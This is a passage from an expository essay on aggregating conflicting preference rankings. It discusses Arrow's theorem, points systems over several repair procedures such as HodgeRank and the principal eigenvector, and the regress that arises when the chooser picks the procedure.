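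But Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings into one ranking can preserve every unanimous preference, order each pair using only the ballots' rankings of that pair, and avoid letting one ballot always decide. For example, a simple cycle of three options has three closest orderings, which conflict in the same way as the three rankings of flats. A majority vote among those orderings restores the cycle that the repair removed.

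A points system avoids this, but its result depends on which procedures are included. If each of the four strict orderings in the first table counts as one ballot, with 3 points for first place down to 0 for last, B comes first with 10 points, followed by D with 6, C with 5 and A with 3. But there are infinitely many eigenvector methods, and if the analyst adds five more, in which a unit of strength stands for a factor of 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, D beats B by 21 points to 20. The analyst could prevent this by weighting each procedure by their confidence in it, but would then have to justify the weights.

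A more cautious approach is to act only on comparisons that all the results share. The strict orderings in the table share only B over C, which is also the only comparison the transitive core keeps. This rules out C but leaves the agent to choose among A, B and D. Without the principal eigenvector, the orderings would also share B over D, so this approach too depends on which procedures the analyst consults. Looking for a compromise may not help either. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) formalises the idea of a middle ground between conflicting statements and proves that there may be none or more than one.

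The agent could also choose the procedure herself. This seems the most respectful solution, since she may have views about whether strong preferences should outweigh numerous weak ones. But her preferences about procedures may conflict too, and repairing them requires a procedure. Suppose that A is the rule of fewest reversals, B is HodgeRank, C is the rule of least total strength, and D is the principal eigenvector, and that her preferences among these methods match the four-option example. Then the rule of fewest reversals, HodgeRank, and the principal eigenvector each select themselves, while the rule of least total strength selects HodgeRank. Asking for her preferences about how to choose among the three methods that select themselves could produce the same pattern again.

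The regress stops if her preferences at some level have no cycles and no contradictions large enough to matter, because the procedures then agree. It may also stop earlier if she can say what her answers meant. If the strength of 5 for D over A counts repeated, independent choices, there is a statistical case for the rule of least total strength. If it was a rough guess and she is sure only of the directions, the methods that use strengths lose their main justification.
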